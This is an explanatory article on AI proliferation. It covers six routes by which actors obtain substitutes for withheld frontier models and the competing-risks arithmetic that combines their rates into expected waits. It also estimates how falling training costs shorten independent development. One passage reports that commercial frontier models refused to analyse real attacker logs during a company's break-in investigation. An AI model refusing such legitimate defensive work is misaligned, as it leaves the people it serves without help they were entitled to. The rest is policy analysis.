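# How independent routes to acquiring frontier AI models combine into an overall proliferation rate

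## What counts as acquiring a frontier model, and by which routes

AI proliferation is the spread of advanced AI capabilities from the developers that first build them to other companies, governments, criminal groups and individuals. Much of the argument about it is over how long a given actor will take to get something as good as a model that its developer keeps to itself. An actor usually has several ways to do this and needs only one to work. A spy agency might steal the model, while a small hospital will most likely wait until somebody publishes one that it can download. An actor's overall proliferation rate combines all the routes open to that actor into a single number, which can be used to calculate an expected wait.

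The question became practical in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic launched a model that the AWS documentation page *Claude Mythos Preview* lists only as a gated research preview, with priority for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months after the launch, it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and against sensitive questions in biology. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about releasing their strongest internal models at all. How much a developer gains by withholding such a model depends on how soon others have an equivalent.

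### What "as good" means

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) compares several definitions and adopts one based on capability alone, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This relative definition suits a question about catching up, but it excludes a model once better ones appear, even though the model's own capabilities haven't changed.

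A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Training is long and expensive, as the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* explains. Anyone who has the weights avoids that expense and can run or modify the model on private machines. An *open-weight* model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells *hosted access*, where customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back.

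An actor with a particular use in mind rarely needs the original model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore dates acquisition from when an actor can first use an *adequate substitute*, a model good enough for a stated use over a stated period. The definition specifies the use because a model can be good enough to find software flaws but unable to run an intrusion on its own.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two Chinese open-weight models lagged further behind closed models on long simulated attacks than on narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long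 attack from beginning to end, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro's performance dropped more sharply. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was never at the frontier for cyber work. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on.

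Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is harder to classify. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it jointly with AISI. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

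Someone who needs a browser exploit clearly could not use Kimi K3 as an adequate substitute for the best models. It might be adequate for someone who attacks small, badly defended networks, even if only one attempt in ten succeeds, provided the failures have no consequences. They had none in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network a single failure could give the attacker away.

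A highly capable model can also be inadequate because it refuses the task. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events while investigating a break-in to its own systems. Commey recounts that the frontier models the company tried through commercial services refused to handle the real attack material. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines.

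### The six routes

Commey lists six routes by which an actor can still get an adequate substitute when a developer restricts the original model: theft, leakage, foreign or competing releases, independent development, distillation, and access through intermediaries. These routes differ a good deal in what the actor obtains and in how easily anyone can take it back.

*Theft* and *leakage* both give the acquirer the full weights of the withheld model. In a theft, someone gets past the developer's security and copies the weights. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that this can happen before the developer has deployed the model. In a leak, someone with legitimate access passes the weights on. Meta's LLaMA is the usual example. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

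An actor can also wait for a *foreign or competing release*. If the new model is open-weight, the actor gets full weights without breaking into anything, although for a different model. AISI notes that users can then remove the safeguards and pass copies on, and that the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. If the competitor sells only hosted access, the actor gets a service that the competitor can cut off.

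*Independent development* gives the actor its own model, along with the people and computing capacity to make the next one. This route costs the most and requires nothing from the original developer, except perhaps the knowledge that such a model is possible. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other groups commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years.

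*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body of frontier developers, calls the original the teacher and the new model the student, and describes the loss of performance as minimal. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent under $600 to make Alpaca, a rough imitation of ChatGPT, by training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model. The student is still best thought of as a partial copy, because it learns from whatever outputs its makers collected and may miss abilities that those outputs didn't show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits, which would be consistent with this but is a conjecture. CNAS (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses a bill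 in Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The "theft" in the bill's title includes extracting capabilities by distillation, even though nobody takes any weights.

Finally, an actor that a developer refuses to serve can buy access through an *intermediary*, a reseller or some other customer with an account. The actor can then use the original model, except for whatever its safeguards block. But the actor holds no copy, so it loses the capability when the developer closes the account.

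Which of these routes exist depends on how strictly a developer withholds its model. Distillation and resale require someone outside the company to be able to send the model requests, so neither is possible when only the developer's staff can use it. Theft, leakage and the work of rivals are unaffected. A gated preview creates a limited opportunity for distillation and resale, since any outside organisation with access could supply outputs or resell its use of the model.

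### Four dates

The measured length of an acquisition depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and effective use by a particular actor.

Kimi K3 shows how the four dates can differ. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, opened hosted access the same day, and promised the weights by July 27 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirmed that the weights appeared on July 27. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot recommends running the published weights on 64 or more accelerators, the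 specialised chips that AI models run on. A national laboratory may have that many, but a small hospital almost certainly does not, so it may never reach the fourth date.

Other developers have left different gaps between these dates. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version, but the weights for Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were downloadable on the day of announcement. Anthropic first gave gated access to Mythos Preview, then about two months later gave general hosted access to a model of the same class. It has not published weights for either.

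Lags that outsiders calculate from announcements can greatly overstate how long a developer took to match an earlier model. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which did better on a wide range of benchmarks, 19 months later, in December 2021. But Anderljung and colleagues noticed that Gopher's documentation points to December 2020 as the time of its development. That means DeepMind had its equivalent about seven months after GPT-3 was announced, a year before the public heard of it.

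### From a wait to a rate

Nobody can name the day on which a given actor will get an adequate substitute, so it makes sense to treat the wait as random and describe it by a *rate*. The rate is the chance per unit of time that the acquisition happens now, given that it has not happened yet; statisticians also call it the hazard rate. The simplest assumption, and the one that Commey makes, is that the rate stays the same over time. If λ (the Greek letter lambda) stands for the rate per year and t for a number of years, then

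average wait = 1/λ

chance of acquisition within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is the constant 2.718... In words, the average wait is one divided by the rate, so doubling the rate halves the wait. The term e^(−λt) is the chance that the actor still has nothing after t years, and subtracting it from one gives the chance that the actor has succeeded by then.

Commey chose a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries to illustrate how the model behaves, and did not measure it. At that rate, the average wait is 1/0.95, or 1.05 years, and the chance of acquisition within one year is 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61%.

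A rate of 0.95 a year gives an actor a 61% chance of acquiring a model within the year, not 95%. If the year is split into twelve months, each with a twelfth of the rate, the chance of success in any one month is about 7.9%. The chance that all twelve months fail is 0.921 to the twelfth power, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of success. Splitting the year into ever smaller pieces brings that figure down to 61%. A rate can also be greater than one. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months.

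Waits are spread unevenly around the average. At a rate of 0.95 a year, half of all such actors would have a substitute within about nine months, but 15% would still lack one after two years. For defenders with fewer resources, Commey uses a rate of 0.70, also illustrative, which gives an average wait of 1.43 years and a 50% chance of having a substitute within one year. The paper's welfare model, which compares release policies by their costs and benefits, is meant to explore the gap between the two groups.

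If the rate is constant, an actor that has tried for a year and failed still faces an average wait of 1.05 years, the same as on the first day. This assumption is plausible for a leak, which might happen at any time, but much less plausible for a company building its own model, which is presumably closer to finishing than it was a year ago.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers listed routes for some years before anyone combined them numerically. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described open-sourcing, reproduction and theft as the "proliferation problem" and collected examples of how long each had taken. Schuett listed hosted access, reproduction, open-sourcing and theft of the weights as four ways for models to spread. Neither combined the routes. Hosted access and open-sourcing are the developer's own choices, whereas Commey's routes are ways to acquire a model that its developer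 has chosen to restrict. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) instead divided the subject by technology, into small, hidden, augmented and open-weight models, plus decentralised processes.

In 2026 Commey gave each route its own constant rate and wrote an actor's combined rate as their sum, which is correct if the routes are independent. The paper assigns values only to the totals, such as 0.95 and 0.70, not to the six individual routes.

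## How separate rates add up to one

Suppose Commey's total of 0.95 a year divides among the six routes as follows for one actor. Like the total, the separate rates are only illustrative.

| Route | Rate per year (illustrative) | Average wait if this were the only route | Chance within one year if this were the only route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign or competing releases | 0.35 | 2.9 years | 30% |
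| Independent development | 0.30 | 3.3 years | 26% |
| Distillation | 0.15 | 6.7 years | 14% |
| Theft | 0.08 | 12.5 years | 7.7% |
| Intermediaries | 0.05 | 20 years | 4.9% |
| Leakage | 0.02 | 50 years | 2.0% |
| All six together | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% |

It takes a little over a year on average for at least one of the six routes to succeed, even though the fastest route alone averages nearly three years and a leak averages fifty.

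### Deriving the sum

The derivation is easiest if you follow the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. An actor has no substitute at time t only if every one of its routes has failed up to then. For a single route j with a constant rate λj, the chance of that is e^(−λj t). If the routes are independent, the chance that they have all failed is the product of the separate chances:

chance of still having nothing after t years = e^(−λ1 t) × e^(−λ2 t) × ... × e^(−λ6 t)

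Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product simplifies to

e^(−(λ1 + λ2 + ... + λ6)t) = e^(−Λt)

where Λ, a capital lambda, is the sum of the six rates. This is the formula for a single route with the constant rate Λ. The actor's overall wait therefore behaves exactly like a wait for one event, and its average is 1/Λ.

For the illustrative actor, the chances that each route fails for a whole year, in the order of the table, are 0.705, 0.741, 0.861, 0.923, 0.951 and 0.980. Their product is 0.387, which equals e^(−0.95). The actor therefore has a 39% chance of ending the year without a substitute and a 61% chance of having one.

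Reliability engineers do the same calculation for a component that can break in several ways. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the rule as "multiply reliabilities and add failure rates", where reliability means the chance of surviving to a given time. The rule assumes that each cause of failure develops independently of the others. Statisticians call this a *competing risks* problem, in which several causes could produce an event and only the first to do so counts.

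The rule holds only if the routes are independent, which they are not if, for example, a thief publishes the stolen weights and so opens another route for everyone else. It also requires a definite point at which an actor gains access. Commey treats an actor as either having an adequate substitute or not, and notes that partial substitutes would need a model with more than two states.

### Adding probabilities by mistake

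Forecasters more often give the chance of something happening within a year than a rate, and these chances cannot be added as rates can. For the illustrative actor, the chance that at least one route succeeds within a year is 61%, but the separate chances add up to 84%. The sum is too high because it counts a year twice if two routes would both have succeeded in it. With two routes that each have a 60% chance, the sum would be 120%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%.

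The correct formula for yearly probabilities p1, p2 and so on again works through the chance of failure:

chance of acquisition within the year = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − p6)

Adding the probabilities causes little error when they are small. Theft and leakage alone have chances of 7.7% and 2.0%, which add up to 9.7%, close to the correct combined chance of 9.5%.

Another method is to convert each probability into a rate, add the rates, and convert the sum back into a probability. If p is the chance within a year, the yearly rate is −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses this conversion in a model of AI catastrophe. A rate of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A route with an estimated 75% chance of succeeding within a year adds about 1.39 to the sum, not 0.75.

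### Which route comes first

The rates also give the chance that each route is the one that succeeds first. In any short interval of length dt, the chance that the actor still has nothing and that route j then succeeds is e^(−Λt) × λj dt. Adding this up over all future times gives

chance that route j comes first = λj/Λ

Theft has a rate of 0.08 out of a total of 0.95, so it comes first 8.4% of the time. Foreign or competing releases come first 37% of the time. With constant rates, these shares don't depend on when the acquisition happens, so an acquisition in the first week is as likely to be a theft as one in the third year.

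When theft is the first route to succeed, it does so after an average of 1.05 years, the same average as for every other route, even though theft alone would take an average of 12.5 years. Slow thefts rarely appear in the record because another route usually succeeds first. Estimating the average wait for a theft from the observed thefts alone would therefore make theft look about twelve times as fast as it is.

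Over a limited period, the chance that route j comes first is its share multiplied by the chance that anything happens at all:

chance that route j comes first, and within t years = (λj/Λ) × (1 − e^(−Λt))

The chance that an actor acquires a model by theft within one year, before acquiring one by any other route, is 5.2%, compared with 7.7% if theft were the only route. If foreign releases ended, it would rise to 6.0% even though security had not changed, because fewer actors would already have a substitute. Medical statisticians deal with the same effect. In an example from *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), a patient's chance of dying of cancer by a given date depends partly on the rate of other deaths, so a treatment that raises that rate can make the cancer figures look better than they should. Likewise, an increase in model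 thefts might mean that developers had become careless, or only that fewer alternatives were available.

Commey uses the limited-period formula for a different race, in which defenders with early access try to deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute.

### What closing a route buys

If a developer or a government closes route j completely and the other rates stay the same, the combined rate falls from Λ to Λ − λj. The average wait then grows by

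1/(Λ − λj) − 1/Λ = (λj/Λ) × 1/(Λ − λj)

The right-hand side is the more useful form. It multiplies the chance that route j would have come first by the average time the actor then waits for one of the other routes.

| Route closed | Chance that it would have come first | Average wait without it | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign or competing releases | 37% | 1.67 years | 7.4 months |
| Independent development | 32% | 1.54 years | 5.8 months |
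| Distillation | 16% | 1.25 years | 2.4 months |
| Theft | 8.4% | 1.15 years | 35 days |
| Intermediaries | 5.3% | 1.11 years | 21 days |
| Leakage | 2.1% | 1.08 years | 8 days |

Perfect protection against theft would delay this actor by only 35 days on average, because theft would come first in about one case out of twelve. In those cases, the actor would have to wait about another 1.15 years on average for one of the other routes, and averaging that delay over all cases gives the 35 days.

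Demographers met the same problem when they asked how much longer people would live without cancer. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, pointed out that cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States. But a cure would have added only 2.265 years, or 3%, to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates, because most of the people saved would have been old enough to die of something else fairly soon. For Keyfitz, the benefit of removing a cause of death depended on the second factor in the formula, which is how long the people saved would live before another cause killed them.

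Closing other routes makes both factors larger. Theft becomes more likely to have been the route that came first, and the wait for an alternative becomes longer. Suppose that the illustrative actor loses its other routes one at a time:

| Routes already closed | Average wait with theft possible | Average wait without theft | Gain from ending theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 years | 1.15 years | 35 days |
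| Foreign or competing releases | 1.67 years | 1.92 years | 3 months |
| Also independent development | 3.3 years | 4.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also distillation | 6.7 years | 14.3 years | 7.6 years |
| Also leakage | 7.7 years | 20 years | 12.3 years |

The rate of theft is 0.08 in every row, but the same security work gains five weeks in the first row and more than twelve years in the last, where theft and intermediaries were the only routes open before it. When a route makes up a small part of the combined rate, halving the combined rate roughly quadruples the time gained by closing that route.

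I would not take the twelve years literally, because that figure depends on an intermediary's rate staying at 0.05 for two decades. The change in the chance of acquisition within one year is a safer measure. Ending theft lowers that chance from 61% to 58% when all six routes are open, and from 12% to 5% when only theft and intermediaries are. The gain is still larger in the second case, but by a much smaller factor than when it is measured in years.

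The gains from closing different routes therefore can't be added together. Ending theft alone gains 35 days and ending foreign releases alone gains 7.4 months, which sum to about 8.5 months, but ending both gains 10.4 months. Keyfitz noted the same difference between removing two causes of death separately and removing them together. A developer that assessed each protective measure separately, with every other route still open, could reject all of them even if the whole package was worthwhile.

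People's behaviour may strengthen this effect. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argued in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that someone protected from one disease has more reason to guard against others, because they have more to lose. They found evidence for this in data from the United Nations' immunization programme. Similarly, an AI developer might spend more on security if it expects nobody to publish a similar model soon. That seems plausible, though evidence about vaccination can't establish it.

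The acquiring actor can respond too. Commey includes a simple model in which an actor's rate has a fixed part and a part that grows with effort. The actor adds effort until further effort would cost more than the earlier access is worth. In that model, lowering the fixed part makes extra effort more worthwhile, so the actor tries harder and recovers some of the lost rate. The delay is therefore shorter than the tables above suggest.

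### Steps within a route

In practice, a route usually contains several tasks rather than the single event with a single rate described so far, and how those tasks combine affects the result. Commey distinguishes alternatives, prerequisites that an actor can pursue in parallel, and tasks that must be done in sequence.

With *alternatives*, any one of several events is enough, so the wait is the shortest of the separate waits and the rates add as before. The rate of 0.35 for foreign or competing releases, for example, could be the sum of the rates for five developers, at 0.07 each. With *parallel prerequisites*, the actor must meet every prerequisite and works on them at the same time, as it might when looking for chips while recruiting engineers, so the wait is the longest of the separate waits. With *successive steps*, each step begins only when the one before it ends, so the times add.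 For example, a company can't train its model until it has somewhere to train it.

Take two independent tasks, each with a constant rate of 2 a year and so an average of six months (also illustrative):

| What the actor needs | Average wait | Chance of finishing within three months | Average wait if one task slows to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either task | 3 months | 63% | 4 months |
| Both, in parallel | 9 months | 15% | 14 months |
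| Both, one after the other | 12 months | 9% | 18 months |

Slowing one task by six months adds one month when the tasks are alternatives, five when they are parallel prerequisites, and the full six when they are successive steps. An obstacle therefore helps most when the actor can't go around it. Removing a prerequisite ends the route, while an actor who loses one alternative can still use the other. Routes can also stop being independent because they share a prerequisite. For example, anyone who steals or downloads a very large model needs enough chips to run it.

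Successive steps also change the timing, even when the average stays the same. A route with a constant rate of 1 a year takes twelve months on average, as do the two successive steps. But it has a 22% chance of succeeding within three months, compared with 9% for the two steps, which would both have to go unusually fast. The combined rate of the two steps starts at zero, because the actor cannot finish the second before the first. It reaches 0.67 a year after three months and 1.33 after twelve, then approaches 2, the rate of the last step alone. From about fifteen months onwards, an actor taking the two steps is more likely to have finished than one on the constant-rate route.

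NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average. One computer has a 45% chance of surviving a 24-month mission. Adding a spare that switches on only when the first fails raises the chance to 81%. The spare lowers the failure rate most at the beginning. After 12 months the pair's failure rate is less than a third of a single computer's, but by 24 months it has risen to almost half.

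A constant rate can thus have the right average and still exaggerate the danger in the first few months. If a developer withholds a model to gain a short head start while its rivals still have several steps to complete, the head start is safer than the average wait implies. Once the rivals have only the last step left, the earlier steps no longer delay them.

Some steps take a fairly fixed time. Commey allows for this in an extension where a developer publishes the weights, but an actor needs a known period to put them to use and can still acquire a substitute elsewhere in the meantime. If the illustrative actor needed exactly six months, it would have a 38% chance of getting a working substitute before then. Its average wait until it could use either the published model or a substitute would be 4.8 months.

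### Rates that rise or fall

The sum doesn't require constant rates. If each route has its own changing rate, the combined rate at any moment is the sum of the separate rates at that moment. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) states this as the general rule for competing risks, and NIST notes that the rule for independent causes holds whatever the pattern of each wait. What changes is the step from a rate to a probability. In place of Λt, the exponent contains the rate accumulated up to time t, often written H(t):

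chance of acquisition within t years = 1 − e^(−H(t))

Suppose the illustrative actor's own model cannot be ready for six months, after which independent development has a rate of 0.60 instead of 0.30. The other five routes still add up to 0.65, so the combined rate is 0.65 for the first half of the year and 1.25 for the second. Over the year, this gives 0.325 + 0.625, the same 0.95 as before, so the chance of acquisition within the year is still 61%. But the chance within the first six months falls from 38% to 28%. NIST recommends the same method for any changing rate, splitting time into weeks or months and treating the rate as constant within each.

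For a smoother change, engineers often use the *Weibull distribution*, which adds one number, the shape, to the constant-rate model. If α sets the time scale and γ (gamma) is the shape, then

chance of acquisition within t years = 1 − e^(−(t/α)^γ)

A shape of 1 gives a constant rate, a shape above 1 a rising rate, and a shape below 1 a falling one. A rising rate suits independent development, because work accumulates. A falling rate might suit theft if a developer keeps finding and fixing weaknesses in its security, but not if attackers improve faster than the defences do.

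Three routes with the same average wait of one year can have very different chances of early success. With a shape of 2, where the rate rises in proportion to time, the chance of success within three months is 5%. With a constant rate it is 22%, and with a shape of 0.5 it is 51%. The average wait alone is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen in the next few months.

The shape also affects how much delay closing a route adds. Keyfitz showed that if the death rate were the same at every age, a 1% cut would lengthen life by 1%. Because death rates rise with age, the same cut would have added only about 0.2% to the life expectancy of American men in 1964. For the illustrative actor, suppose that all six rates rose in proportion to time but kept the same shares and the same 1.05-year average. Ending theft would then add 17 days instead of 35, and ending foreign releases would add 3.3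 months instead of 7.4. The delays are shorter because, by the time the closed route would have succeeded, the rates of the other routes have risen and one of them soon succeeds. If all six rates instead fell over time, with a shape of 0.5, ending theft would add 74 days.

Commey suggests a possible extension: a Weibull model with separate rates for theft, leakage, independent development and foreign releases. This would require estimating how each rate changes over time as well as its average, which would take considerably more evidence than estimating a single number for each route.

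## Building a comparable model independently

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so an actor that can't afford its own frontier model today may be able to afford an equivalent later. The simplest way to estimate the wait is to calculate when the cost will fall to the actor's budget. This gives a date rather than a rate, and the date depends heavily on how fast the cost falls.

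### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost to two sources. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more *compute*, the calculation that training consumes. Algorithms improve too, so a developer needs less compute for the same performance. If f_h turns an investment of i dollars into compute, and f_a turns compute into performance p, then

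p = f_a(f_h(i))

and both functions rise over time. The combined savings can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A developer can use the savings to reach the same performance for less money or higher performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call the first the *access effect*, because it lets more actors reach a given capability, and the second the *performance effect*. In their example, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. The large investor is the first to train a model with some "Capability X". Further savings bring that capability within reach of the company and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor has a much better model.

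If costs keep falling, the access effect eventually lets anyone with a reasonable budget reach a fixed capability. They may still not catch up with the frontier, because the performance effect moves the frontier as well. An adequate substitute is usually a fixed target, since it only has to be good enough for a stated use. But an attacker whose victims keep adopting better defensive models may need a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a performance ceiling, where extra performance stops being useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to stay ahead.

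### When the cost meets the budget

Suppose a comparable model costs C today, the actor can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor r every year. After t years the cost is C/r^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = ln(C/B)/ln(r)

For example, if a model costs $1 billion to build and the cost falls threefold a year, it will cost about $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three. By the formula, an actor with $50 million could afford it after ln(20)/ln(3) years, or about 2.7 years.

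Because the date depends on the logarithm of the budget, even doubling the budget to $100 million brings the date forward by less than eight months.

The same actor, with a fixed $50 million, falls further behind as the frontier advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year. If hardware gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, spending on those models must grow about 3.8 times a year, so next year's frontier model would cost $3.8 billion. With the total cost of matching a given model falling 3.9-fold a year, the actor would match today's model in 2.2 years and next year's in 4.2 years, which is 3.2 years after it appears. Each model does come within reach, but the actor's lag grows from 2.2 to 3.2 years over the two years between those matches, or about half a year every year.

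### How fast the cost falls

The yearly factor r is the improvement in hardware multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, so r is about 3.9.

Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5× a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale, compared models' scores with their training compute, and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025),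 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a final estimate of 20× a year, lower than the figure in its title.

The lowest figures come from a contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as quickly as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* combines the contest's records with earlier reproductions of GPT-2 and estimates a yearly improvement by a factor of 1.6 from algorithms alone, or about 2.2 from algorithms and better use of data together.

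The table applies each estimate to the illustrative case, with hardware improving 1.3 times a year throughout.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Yearly fall in cost | Wait for the illustrative actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, with data | 2.2× | 2.9× | 2.9 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3× | 3.9× | 2.2 years |
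| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 4.6× | 2.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 7.8× | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 13× | 1.2 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 26× | 0.9 years |

Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. MIRI measures how quickly the least compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. That is the right measure for this route, but some of the savings come from distilling the first model. Anyone who uses the 20-fold figure here and then adds a separate rate for distillation counts distillation twice. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so their sixfold figure is a better fit for a developer working without distillation.

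Their figure is still very uncertain. It depends on how much capability extra compute adds, which they could estimate for only three families of Meta's Llama models. The resulting range runs from no algorithmic improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. The illustrative actor would wait more than eleven years with no improvement and less than nine months with a 50-fold improvement each year.

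MIRI's method gives even more scattered results, from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year depending on the capability level. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took this scatter as a sign that the method was unreliable, and pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Yet the critic agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and this agreement is better evidence than any single number in the table.

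Better algorithms may save a small developer less than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that their benefit grows with the size of the training run. For runs of about 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. An earlier estimate for language models in general was 22,000-fold. The paper attributes most of the gains at large scale to the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If progress depends on a few such changes, costs probably fall in jumps, and an individual with a small budget will wait longer than the formula suggests.

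Actual dollar figures exist for at least one model, OpenAI's largest GPT-2, which cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year from all causes. This is slower than any rate in the table, but GPT-2 is a very small model.

### A rate that starts near zero

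If C, B and r were known exactly, the rate for this route would be zero until the crossing date. Uncertainty spreads the date out, but it doesn't make the rate constant. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that the true yearly improvement in algorithms lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Taking its best guess of 10 as the midpoint, and splitting the remaining 20% equally between the two ends, gives these figures for the illustrative actor:

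| Period | Chance of having crossed by the end | Average rate during the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 8.6 months | 10% | 0.15 a year |
| 8.6 to 14 months | 50% | 1.3 a year |
| 14 months to 3.1 years | 90% | 0.8 a year |

The rate starts low and rises almost ninefold. It falls somewhat in the last period because a long wait is a sign that costs are falling slowly. A constant rate with the same 14-month median would be 0.59 a year and give a 35% chance of crossing in the first 8.6 months, instead of 10%.

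An actor that can pay for a model still has to assemble a team, collect data and complete a training run, which moves the whole curve later. Any single rate for independent development, such as the illustrative 0.30 used earlier, is best read as an average over a stated period.

An actor that already has enough money has passed its crossing date, so the only remaining delay is the time it takes to decide to build the model and then build it.

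### Who reproduced earlier models

Anderljung and colleagues include a table headed "Time to Proliferate" with five examples, but only two of them involve independent development. DeepMind took about seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3, and a group of researchers took about two years to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The researchers' version, OpenFold, needed much less training data than the original. The other three examples involve different routes. Nvidia published StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces; LLaMA leaked; and the makers of Alpaca used distillation.

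The second wait looks shorter if a model only has to come close to the original to count as comparable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

GPT-3 has the most detailed history. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models up to 2022. Meta completed the first deliberate replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI published its work. The only other project with that explicit aim, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, did not succeed. Several other companies built comparable models from May 2021 onwards without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

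The difference in resources was considerable:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These costs are estimates, and the range for GPT-3's total runs from $15 million to $130 million. Taken at face value, the total fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year, close to the threefold fall in the illustrative case. C should include experiments because GPT-3's total in the table was about four times the cost of its final run. Leaving out a factor of four would make the crossing look 1.3 years too early if costs fall threefold a year.

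Rethink Priorities concluded, with 85% confidence, that every publicly known model of this kind came from a company that specialised in machine learning and had over $10 million, or from such a company working with academics or a state. No university, small independent group or government laboratory had built one alone. The main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding skilled people.

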